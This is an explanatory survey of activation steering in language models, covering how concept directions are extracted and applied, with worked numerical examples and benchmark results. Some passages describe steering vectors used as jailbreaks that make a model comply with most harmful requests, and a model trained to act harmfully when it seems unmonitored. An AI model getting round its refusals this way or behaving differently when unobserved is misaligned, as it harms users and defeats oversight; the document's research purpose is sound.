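# Steering large language models by their internal concept directions to suppress harmful or unwanted outputs

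## What it means to steer a language model from the inside

Concept steering changes what a large language model writes by changing the numbers inside it while it runs. A large language model continues text one small piece at a time, computing many long lists of numbers to produce each piece. Some directions in those lists are associated with concepts such as flattery, honesty or the refusal of a request. Steering pushes the numbers along such a direction, or against it, to change the text. Researchers mainly want to use steering for safety, for example to make a model refuse a request for a weapon recipe or stop flattering its user. It is hard to do this without changing the rest of the model's behavior.

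### One sentence through the model

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses "I hate you because" as a test prompt. The model first splits this text into four tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019 on which Turner and colleagues ran many of their experiments, and up to tens of thousands in large models.

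The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "because" can come to hold something about "hate" and "you". The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

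vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers, and each output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's value for one token at one layer is called an activation.

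After the last layer, the model converts the activation at "because" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Turner and colleagues report that, without steering, the model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen".

They then ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. The difference is a steering vector. They multiplied it by a number, the steering strength, and added the result to the activations of the original prompt at the same layer. They changed neither the prompt nor the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and used in every run. The new continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". It does not quite follow from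 "I hate you because", which suggests that steering can make text less coherent. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the later layers processed the steering vector as they would a contribution from an earlier layer.

### Concepts as directions

It is not obvious that subtracting one list of 1,600 numbers from another should leave anything like affection. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions that add and scale. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates its two parts. "Composition as Addition" means that when several concepts are present at once, the activation is the sum of their vectors. "Intensity as Scaling" means that a stronger presence of a concept is a longer vector in the same direction. In symbols,

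activation ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one concept and each α is the amount of it in this particular activation.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Steering toward one concept requires only that this concept behave linearly at the layer where steering is applied, though steering without affecting any other concept requires much more.

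Steering one concept can also change another, as a toy example with two numbers per activation instead of 1,600 shows. Suppose flattery has the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure the flattery in an activation of (2, 1), we multiply the matching entries and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. To steer with strength 3, we add three times the direction, which changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the flattery reading by exactly 3, to 5. But if politeness has the direction (1, 0), its reading also rises, unintentionally, from 2 to 3.8. This interference disappears only if the two directions are perpendicular. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular. Concept directions are not random, though, and Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *PaCE* that those of related concepts are often not fully perpendicular.

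The toy case also explains why researchers look for directions rather than single entries in the list. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. No single entry is special, so a concept may well be spread across all of them.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

Most people who want a model to behave differently prompt it with an instruction. Prompting changes only the input text and requires only the ability to send text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on chosen examples. It requires data, computing time, and either access to the weights or a provider that sells training as a service. The change applies to every request until someone trains the model again or loads the old weights.

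Steering changes a model's activations during a run and leaves the input text and the weights unchanged. This requires control of the software that runs the model. Anyone can steer a model whose weights are public, and a company can steer its own closed model, but a customer who reaches a closed model only through a text interface normally cannot. This is one reason so much of the evidence on steering comes from small open models.

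Luo and colleagues note that a supplier who fine-tunes must pay for data and training again whenever a new kind of unwanted output appears, while good prompts are found by trial and error and may fail on cases no one has tested. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) say an advantage of steering is that an operator can switch it on or off, or change its strength, for each request.

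Turner and colleagues had a more ambitious reason for changing a model's activations. They suspected that this might bring out combinations of abilities that prompting cannot. For example, a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may be capable of both eloquence and mathematics. But if no text in its training data combined the two, a model that predicts that data accurately will give eloquent mathematics a low probability, and perhaps no prompt will produce it. Adding to the activations might trigger both abilities at once. Their experiments on topic, sentiment and toxicity do not settle whether this works.

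Steering can overlap with fine-tuning. Representation engineering, the wider field, includes any technique that manipulates a model's internal representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. Wehner and colleagues include in the field methods that find a direction in the activations and then alter the weights to produce the same shift permanently.

### Reading and writing

The toy calculation used one direction twice, first to read the activation without changing it and then to add something to it. Reading lets an operator monitor how strongly a concept is present while the model answers, and raise an alarm or stop the output if needed. Changing the activations is steering. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) calls these two uses representation reading and representation control.

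Zou and colleagues showed that reading a model's activations, without changing them, can reveal information about the right answer that the model's output does not reflect. They tested the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat, a model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under the standard scoring method, which takes the answer the model gives the highest probability, it was right 29.9% of the time. They then found a direction for truthfulness in its activations and picked the answer with the highest reading along that direction. This raised accuracy to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the examples they used to derive the direction.

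Reading a concept accurately from a model's activity does not prove that the model uses it. A thermometer on an engine tracks how hard the engine works, but heating the thermometer does not affect the engine. Zou and colleagues therefore treat reading as evidence of correlation only, and list three further experiments: strengthening or weakening the activity to see whether behaviour changes, removing it to see what the model can no longer do, and restoring it to see whether the behaviour returns. The first experiment is steering, so steering also tests whether a direction affects behaviour.

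Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, describe the hope that if concepts are directions, the same directions should serve to interpret a model and to control it. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that reads a concept well may fail to control it. Successful control is also limited evidence of how a model represents a concept. A direction that turns refusal on and off does have a causal influence on refusal, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it need not be the only place where the model represents refusal, and that pushing along it may work by disturbing several things at once.

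### From word vectors to a field

The idea is older than today's large language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that rough arithmetic worked on a language model's word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", so the difference between "woman" and "man" acted as a direction for gender. How well this arithmetic worked depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on early analogy tests but below 30% on a larger one.

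Image generation came next. In 2016, researchers made generated faces smile by shifting activations along a particular direction. The early methods for language models were laborious. One from 2020 used a separate classifier to nudge the activations as the model generated text. Another, from 2022, extracted "steering vectors" from a model without changing its weights, but each new vector required its own optimisation.

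Turner and colleagues removed that step in August 2023. Their method, Activation Addition, needs one pair of prompts and a subtraction. In one experiment, they built a vector for weddings and added it at each layer of GPT-2-XL in turn. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues named the field representation engineering. They contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from its neurons and connections upward. Their top-down approach starts from whole patterns of activation and tries to identify the high-level concepts they carry. They tested it on honesty, power-seeking, harmlessness, emotion and memorised text, among other things.

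The field has grown quickly since then. Wehner and colleagues' early 2025 survey drew on more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the preceding year. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Wehner and colleagues describe every method in the field as first identifying how a model represents a concept, then using that representation to control the model. The first step may compare activations on contrasting inputs, as Turner and colleagues did. It may instead search for a change that produces the wanted outputs, or learn many features without labels and pick out the relevant one. Wehner and colleagues also write that, for practical use, methods still needed to steer several concepts at once, handle long outputs, work reliably, handle inputs unlike those used to find the direction, and preserve the model's general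 ability.

### How to tell whether steering worked

The most common measure in safety work is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with under a jailbreak. A jailbreak is usually a prompt written to get past a model's trained refusals, but steering can also bypass them from inside the model. A second model generally judges the responses, and definitions of success vary a little. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) counts the harmful prompts the model complies with. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) counts how many of 520 harmful prompts draw an unsafe answer. Rates from two papers are comparable only if the prompts and the judge match.

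A model that refuses every prompt has a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Siu and colleagues left the obvious experiment of pushing a model toward refusal out of their benchmark because earlier work had shown that it makes models refuse indiscriminately. Researchers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

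A model that produces gibberish would pass both tests, since gibberish neither helps an attacker nor declines a request. Perplexity can detect this failure by measuring how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an open model from Meta, away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 and the perplexity of its text rose from 8.9 to 13.8. A rival method that adjusts the choice of each token reduced toxicity to a similar level, 0.122, but with a perplexity of 56.6.

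Perplexity can favor dull or repetitive text because such text is predictable. Many studies therefore use a judge model to score fluency or coherence. Chia and colleagues use a scale on which 0 means incoherent text, 50 means somewhat inconsistent messaging, and 100 means a fully consistent tone and flow. These scores come closer to what a reader would notice, but they reflect any biases the judge model has.

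A steered model can also write fluent text that is wrong, so two standard tests check whether it still knows things and can still reason. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, so blind guessing scores 25%. GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. GSM8K can reveal damage that MMLU misses, because the model usually has to write out several steps while the steering is active, and one mistake can spoil the answer. A multiple-choice question may need only a single letter. The strongest current models score close to the maximum on both tests, but the tests are still useful for detecting a drop in performance after steering.

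Even together, these measures miss some side effects of steering, such as shifts in political leaning. Siu and colleagues steered three small open models to reduce hallucination, meaning made-up or unsupported statements, and then tested the models' agreement with political opinions. Depending on the model, agreement shifted by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left.

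## How a concept direction is extracted

Turner and colleagues computed a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on one word from its activations on another. Later methods use more data, and some replace the subtraction with a classifier or with training through the whole model. In most methods, a researcher collects texts in which a concept is present and texts in which it is absent, runs the model on both, and records the activations at some layer and token. The methods differ mainly in how they turn these two sets of activations into one direction.

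### Difference in means

A single pair gives a noisy vector. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" contains everything that separates the two words, including how common they are and what usually follows them. In 2023 Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages over many contrastive pairs. To find a direction for sycophancy, for example, they run the model twice on the same multiple-choice question, once with the letter of the flattering answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer. The two texts share their topic, length and style, so whatever the model computes about those largely cancels. The formula is

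steering vector = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Suppose an activation has only two entries. Two texts with the concept give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two texts without it give (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 0). Dividing this difference by its length, 3, gives the unit direction (1, 0). The second entry varies from text to text, but it averages 2 in both groups, so the direction's second entry is 0.

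Subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same result whenever the pairs are balanced, as *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) notes. Here, the two differences are (3, −1) and (3, 1), and their average is again (3, 0).

The calculation can be done at every layer and token position, so it produces many candidate vectors. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of choosing among them. Some researchers test the candidates and keep the one with the strongest or clearest effect, while others use a statistic such as the similarity between candidates.

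The method is appealing because it needs only one run of the model per text and no training. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found it among the best methods for detecting concepts in activations.

Subtracting averages can miss a real difference. If texts with a concept give readings of −3 and 3 along some direction, and texts without it give 0 and 0, both averages are 0, so subtracting them gives 0. Pham and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each activation by a fixed random matrix, which gives a longer list of numbers, and then shrinking the negative entries. If −3 becomes −0.3 and 3 stays the same, the averages are 1.35 and 0, and subtracting them gives 1.35. They add the steering vector in this larger space, then reverse both steps to return to an ordinary activation.

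### Principal components and probes

Zou and colleagues also start with differences between contrasting activations, but they use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of averaging. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors is most spread out. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the method collects the difference vectors at each layer, finds their first principal component, and uses it either to read the concept or to steer.

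In the worked example the differences are (3, −1) and (3, 1). Their squared readings add up to 18 along (1, 0) and to 2 along (0, 1), so the first principal component is (1, 0), the same direction as before. But PCA has three problems that averaging avoids. First, textbook PCA begins by subtracting the average, which here leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the first component becomes (0, 1), which has nothing to do with the concept. Second, the result depends on how the examples are paired. If we match (4, 1) with (3, 2) and (6, 3) with (1, 2), the average difference stays at (3, 0), but the first component tilts to about (0.99, 0.16). Third, a principal component has no sign, so the calculation doesn't show which direction along it means more of the concept. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature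 learning*, choose the sign by checking whether the readings correlate positively or negatively with the labels.

Researchers can also find a direction by training a linear probe, a small classifier. The probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict whether the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels. The list of weights is a direction that researchers can add to activations.

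The direction that best separates two groups is not always the one that joins their averages. A classical formula for the former, Fisher's linear discriminant, is

probe direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (difference in means)

where S is a matrix that records how the activations vary within each group. Pham and colleagues point out that the two directions coincide when this variation is the same in every direction. In the worked example it isn't, and the formula gives (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). The reason is that in the group with the concept the two entries rise together, from (4, 1) to (6, 3), so subtracting one from the other cancels that variation. As a classifier the new direction is better. Both texts with the concept now read 2.12, while those without it read −0.71 and 0.71, so the gap between the groups grows from 1 to 1.41.

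Adding the probe's direction as a steering vector lowers the second entry of the activation, although that entry has the same average with and without the concept. The probe uses the entry to correct its reading, so steering with its direction also applies that correction, which isn't part of the concept. This is one way a direction that reads a concept well can control it badly, as Zou and colleagues warned.

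Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful, largely avoids the problem. It works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Probes identify the heads whose activity best separates true statements from false ones. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, the method then uses the difference in means at each chosen head to shift its activity.

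### Recursive Feature Machines

The methods so far assume that a concept changes activations in a roughly linear way. In *Aggregate and conquer*, the preprint of a paper that appeared in *Science* in February 2026, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption when they look for the direction. They still get an ordinary vector to add. Their tool, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), repeats two steps.

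The first step trains a predictor that guesses the label of an activation from its similarity to activations with known labels. The similarity between two activations x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

so it falls from 1 toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate that L controls. The matrix M determines how much a distance counts in each direction. At the start all directions count equally.

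The second step measures what the predictor is sensitive to. At each training activation it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction fastest. It then multiplies each gradient by itself to form a matrix and averages these matrices over the training set:

new M = average of (gradient × gradientᵀ)

With gradients of (2, 0) at one activation and (1, 0) at another, the new M has 2.5 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, only differences in the first entry affect the distance between activations. After a few rounds, the method uses the top eigenvector of M, here (1, 0), as the concept direction. This is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall.

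Beaglehole and colleagues do this separately at every layer, using the activation of the last token in each prompt. The prompts must be labeled but don't have to come in pairs, and 64 of them can be enough. The team reports steering Llama models and Gemma, Google's family of open models, toward targets that earlier work had not tried, including particular programming languages and Shakespearean English. The contrastive methods they tested failed on some of these targets.

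### Which token, which layer, how many examples

Davarmanesh and colleagues, who share an author with Beaglehole and colleagues, found that a more mundane choice matters more to this success than the nonlinear predictor. They tested five extraction methods on 512 concepts, such as a fear of marriage, a love of Copenhagen or expertise in number theory. For each concept, they took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before half of them.

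The token at which activations are recorded affects how well the resulting vector steers, and the better choice can differ by concept. Every prompt to Llama-3.1-8B ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. By that point the model has read the whole prompt. With RFM, vectors from the opening marker steered toward fears 74.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% for vectors from the closing marker. For moods, the closing marker did better, at 99.0% compared with 72.5%.

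Davarmanesh and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the model's own attention. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a share of attention, and the shares add up to 1. At each layer, they take the activation of whichever of the four tokens attends most to the added instruction. They also replace the yes-or-no labels with soft labels. They label each prompt that contains the instruction with the share of attention the instruction receives, because "Take on the role of someone who is afraid of snakes" should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?"

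| Recipe | Closing marker at every layer | Token chosen by attention | Token chosen by attention, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machine | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% | not applicable |
| Principal components | 40.9% | 73.8% | not applicable |
| Logistic regression probe | 44.6% | 69.7% | not reported |
| Linear regression probe | 40.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

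These are average steering scores on Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the token raises the score for difference in means by 32 points, while switching from difference in means to RFM at the better token adds only 4. Comparing recipes at one fixed token can therefore mostly measure how well that token suits each recipe. Soft labels account for most of RFM's remaining lead, and there is no obvious way to use them in a plain average.

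Davarmanesh and colleagues tried several steering strengths for each question and counted only the best answer, as judged by GPT-4o, so someone who has to fix one strength in advance should expect lower scores. They did not measure how the vectors affected the rest of the model's behavior. They tried extra strengths with soft labels, but these do not explain the gain, because yes-or-no labels still scored about 78% with the same set of strengths.

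Researchers agree less on which layers to use. Turner and colleagues tried one layer at a time, while Beaglehole and colleagues steer nearly all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Davarmanesh and colleagues found the most attention to the instruction between layers 5 and 20, though steering every layer still worked best. In an 80-layer Llama model, steering about half the layers did nearly as well as steering 70. The useful layers were mostly toward the front in that model and toward the back in two Qwen models from Alibaba, so a layer that works in one model may not work in another.

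The number of examples needed also varies. Activation Addition needs one pair, RFM can work with 64 prompts, and Pham and colleagues used 128 examples on each side for one of their vectors. Adding examples doesn't always help. When Davarmanesh and colleagues went from 400 prompts to 1,200, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 74.7% to 72.1% with yes-or-no labels but rose from 83.0% to 85.9% with soft labels. On the older Llama-3.1-70B, soft labels scored 72.5% at 400 prompts, compared with 83.0% for yes-or-no labels, and caught up only at 1,200.

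### What else gets into the vector

Averaging reduces random noise while preserving consistent differences between the two groups. If the noise in each example is independent, using four times as many examples halves the noise in the average. More examples do not shrink a confound, which is something else that differs between the groups along with the concept.

Suppose that in the worked example the texts with the concept are also longer, and that the extra length adds 2 to the second entry of their activations, which become (4, 3) and (6, 5). The difference in means becomes (3, 2), and the unit direction becomes (0.83, 0.55). Steering with this vector strengthens the concept but also makes the text longer. Using more examples with the same flaw would not correct the vector. The multiple-choice format of CAA keeps length and topic fixed, but it can introduce another confound. If the concept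 is flattery and the flattering answer is always (A), the vector will partly encode a preference for the letter A, so the position of the flattering answer has to vary.

Davarmanesh and colleagues' prompts have this kind of flaw, since the prompts that include the concept are longer by a whole instruction. They suspect the extra length matters, because steering worked less well when they chose tokens by how far the activation moved instead of by attention. They suggest that some of this movement reflected only the tokens' position in the text.

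The wording of the pairs also affects the extracted direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but no type was clearly best. All seven had the intended effect on average, and all had the opposite effect on some individual answers.

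Sometimes the pairs capture a different concept from the one the researcher intended. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine extraction methods on four open models, using data that ranged from personality descriptions to the models' own decisions in a task. The models' self-reported appetite for risk and their actual risk-taking varied along largely separate directions. A vector extracted from pairs of questionnaire answers may therefore change only the questionnaire answers.

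Synthetic texts can be better data than a model's real outputs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used short synthetic texts with and without repetition to build a direction that would stop a small Qwen model from repeating itself. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked substantially better than using the Qwen model's own outputs. A likely reason is that short synthetic texts can differ in only one respect.

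Two checks can also help predict how reliable steering will be before it is tried. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the differences from each pair point in similar directions. The differences in the worked example, (3, −1) and (3, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Across 36 datasets, Braun also found that steering worked better when the two groups of activations were well separated along the line joining their means. Neither check catches a confound, since a consistent difference in text length would pass both.

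Another option is to clean the vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned features. Their SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features. They average each feature's strength over the texts with the concept and over the texts without it, keep the 1,000 to 10,000 features with the largest gaps between the two averages, and set the rest to zero. Then they turn the result back into activations, add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and extract the direction as usual. For difference in means, this amounts to writing the vector in terms of SAE features and deleting the small terms.

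Zhao and colleagues tested this on six concepts with 50 prompts each, measuring success as the increase in answers that showed the intended behavior compared with no steering. For difference in means, the best setting raised the success rate from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 38% to 46% for AI coordination, a willingness to cooperate with other AI systems, but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. Denoising the probes gave mixed results, with AI coordination falling from 24% to 12% even at the best setting. With 50 prompts, a gain of eight percentage points is only four answers, and picking the best of four settings further inflates the results. A more basic problem is that the filter removes features that barely differ between the groups, so it leaves in a strong confound, which differs a lot.

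### Vectors trained by gradient descent

All these recipes derive the vector from activations and hope that it will change the output. It is also possible to start from the output. The researcher freezes the model's weights, adds a vector v at some layer, and adjusts v, step by step, to make a desired response more likely. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes two common objectives. The simpler one maximises

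log p(desired response | prompt, with v added)

over a set of prompts and responses. The other, reference-free preference steering, trains the vector so that the model prefers the desired response to a neutral one. This is more pointed, because raising the probability of both responses together earns nothing.

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* trained one vector per layer in this way for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had learned only to continue text. The steered model behaved much like a chat assistant, ending its turns properly and consistently referring to itself as an AI.

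Because the training objective specifies the output directly, a single example can be enough. A researcher can take one harmful request and train a vector that makes the model begin its answer with "Here's a step-by-step guide". On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one such vector led the model to comply with 93.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Starting the model's answer with similar words, without the vector, led it to comply with 30.0%, so the vector did more than produce the opening words.

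The choice of example matters greatly. Of 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B, each trained on one prompt, the best reached 96.9% and only three exceeded 70%. In practice, someone has to train several vectors and test them on a few more prompts, so the result depends on more than one example.

One-example vectors are most useful where no contrastive data exist. For example, a model might behave badly only on unknown inputs, so nobody can collect examples of the bad behavior. One experiment used a model trained to choose harmful actions whenever it seemed to be unmonitored. Adding a vector trained on a single prompt where the model behaved well made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of such prompts. Subtracting the vector changed 83.4% of the harmful choices to harmless ones. An earlier attempt with CAA, also restricted to prompts where the model behaved well, had produced a vector that caused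 harmful choices whether the researchers added or subtracted it.

### Averaging or training

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that trained vectors steer more effectively while preserving the quality of the text, and cause fewer unwanted effects on other behaviors. He cites two earlier papers and his own companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. As that title suggests, the form of the intervention, adding one vector, can stay the same while the way of estimating that vector changes.

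Training probably has some advantage over difference in means, because it accounts for everything that later layers do with the vector, whereas difference in means does not use what the model writes. But training requires many backward passes through the model and examples of good responses. The size of its advantage also depends on how well the difference-in-means baseline was chosen. Davarmanesh and colleagues did not test gradient-trained vectors, but their 32-point gain from using a better token suggests that a carelessly chosen difference in means is a weak baseline.

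The other argument for averaging is that the result is easier to understand. Anyone can inspect the examples behind a difference in means and ask what separates them, whereas a trained vector only has to produce the right outputs, however it does so. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers toward four different tasks depending on how strongly he adds it, and few people would call that a concept direction. But he does not accept that averages are more natural. He replies that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also a strange object, and that anyone who thinks it is closer to the model's real concepts should say precisely in what sense.

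He seems to be right on that point, because different directions can steer a model toward the same behavior. One-example vectors for the same behavior have very low cosine similarity with one another. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show that many different vectors at a layer can have practically the same effect on behavior, and that adding an orthogonal perturbation to a steering vector often makes almost no difference. It is still easier to trace how an average was produced than a trained vector, which helps when something goes wrong, but successful steering doesn't show that either is the model's own direction for a concept.

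Good steering directions may not require training. Each neuron in a model's MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steer with these vectors. They choose neurons without labeled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most and automated descriptions of what it does. They report that the vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

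## Ways of changing an activation

Steering uses a concept direction to edit an activation. The common edits differ in how far they move the activation and whether that distance depends on the activation's original value.

In a simple example, the harmful direction is v = (1, 0), so an activation's first entry is its harm reading and its second entry stands for everything else. A request for a weapon recipe gives the activation (5, 4), and a question about baking bread gives (1, 4). In the formulas below, h is the activation before the edit, h′ is the activation after it, v has length 1, and h·v is the reading along v.

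### Adding, projecting, rotating and capping

The simplest edit adds the same vector to every activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from the concept. With α = −3, the weapon request's activation moves from (5, 4) to (2, 4), which is roughly what the operator wanted. But the baking question's activation moves from (1, 4) to (−2, 4). It had little harm to remove, and steering may have moved it outside the range of ordinary activations.

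Addition assumes that the same shift suits every input and that its correct size is known. Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Angular Steering* that the size is hard to set because activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, so the same α is a large push in an early layer and a small one in a late layer. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) address this in *The Assistant Axis* by scaling the vector to the average length of activations at the layer where they add it.

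Orthogonal projection has no strength to tune. It removes the whole component along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Both example activations become (0, 4). Projection assumes that zero is the right reading for text without the concept, which may be false. Vu and Nguyen found that in one Qwen model, harmful and harmless prompts had average readings on opposite sides of zero. If a harmless prompt has a reading of −3, projection raises it to 0, which moves the prompt toward the harmful ones. Projection also removes any part of other concepts' directions that lies along v, a problem that oblique projection is meant to avoid. Because projection is the same linear operation for every activation, developers can build it into the model's weights.

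Rotation turns the activation toward or away from v without changing its length:

h′ = r(γv + √(1 − γ²)u)

In this formula, r is the length of h, and u is the direction of what remains of h after projection. The operator chooses γ, the cosine between the new activation and v. Setting γ = 0 moves the weapon request to (0, 6.4) and the baking question to (0, 4.1). This removes the harm reading, as projection does, but increases the other entry to keep the length constant. Setting γ = 0.3 moves the weapon request to (1.9, 6.1), but it raises the baking question's harm reading from 1 to 1.2 because that question's original cosine was only 0.24.

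Rotation assumes that a concept lies in an activation's direction, not its length. One good reason to think so is that most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before the attention part or the MLP processes it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested the assumption with probes on seven models and four concept datasets. Probes given only the directions of activations did almost as well as probes given the full activations, while probes given only the lengths did little better than chance. Addition changes both direction and length. For example, subtracting 3v from (5, 4) turns it by about 25 degrees and shortens it from 6.4 to 4.5.

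Length still matters because later layers add their outputs to the activation at its full length, so a shorter activation gives those outputs more weight. Under strong steering, Aparin and Gaintseva got more fluent text by letting the length grow a little than by holding it fixed.

The formula above rotates each activation in its own plane, the one that contains h and v. Vu and Nguyen use one fixed plane for all activations:

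h′ = h − p + |p|(cos θ · v + sin θ · w)

Here p is the part of h that lies in the plane, θ is the target angle, and w is a second axis perpendicular to v. They derive w from the first principal component of the directions extracted at different layers. The part of h outside the plane does not change. In an adaptive version, they rotate only activations whose reading along v is positive.

It isn't clear how much rotation improves on addition in practice. *GGSS* (2026) compared the two on models that process both images and text, using the same rule for when to steer. It reports no clear difference on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. On a 12-billion-parameter model, rotation reduced bias more, and addition lowered the score on a general test of image understanding by 6.3 percentage points.

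Activation capping changes an activation only when its reading leaves a set range. With a ceiling τ, the formula is

h′ = h − max(h·v − τ, 0)v

A ceiling of 2 lowers the weapon request's activation to (2, 4) and leaves the baking question's unchanged. Replacing max with min turns the ceiling into a floor.

| Edit | Weapon request (5, 4) | Baking question (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3v | (2, 4) | (−2, 4) |
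| Project | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Rotate to a right angle with v | (0, 6.4) | (0, 4.1) |
| Ceiling of 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 4) |

Capping depends on having a normal range that can be measured. Lu and colleagues set a floor on readings along the Assistant Axis, a direction that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's usual assistant character. To find the range, they took readings from 912,000 samples of models answering questions, sometimes as themselves and sometimes in a role. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. That floor is also about the average reading for the ordinary assistant's answers, so many of those answers must fall slightly below it, and even this edit gives some harmless text a small push.

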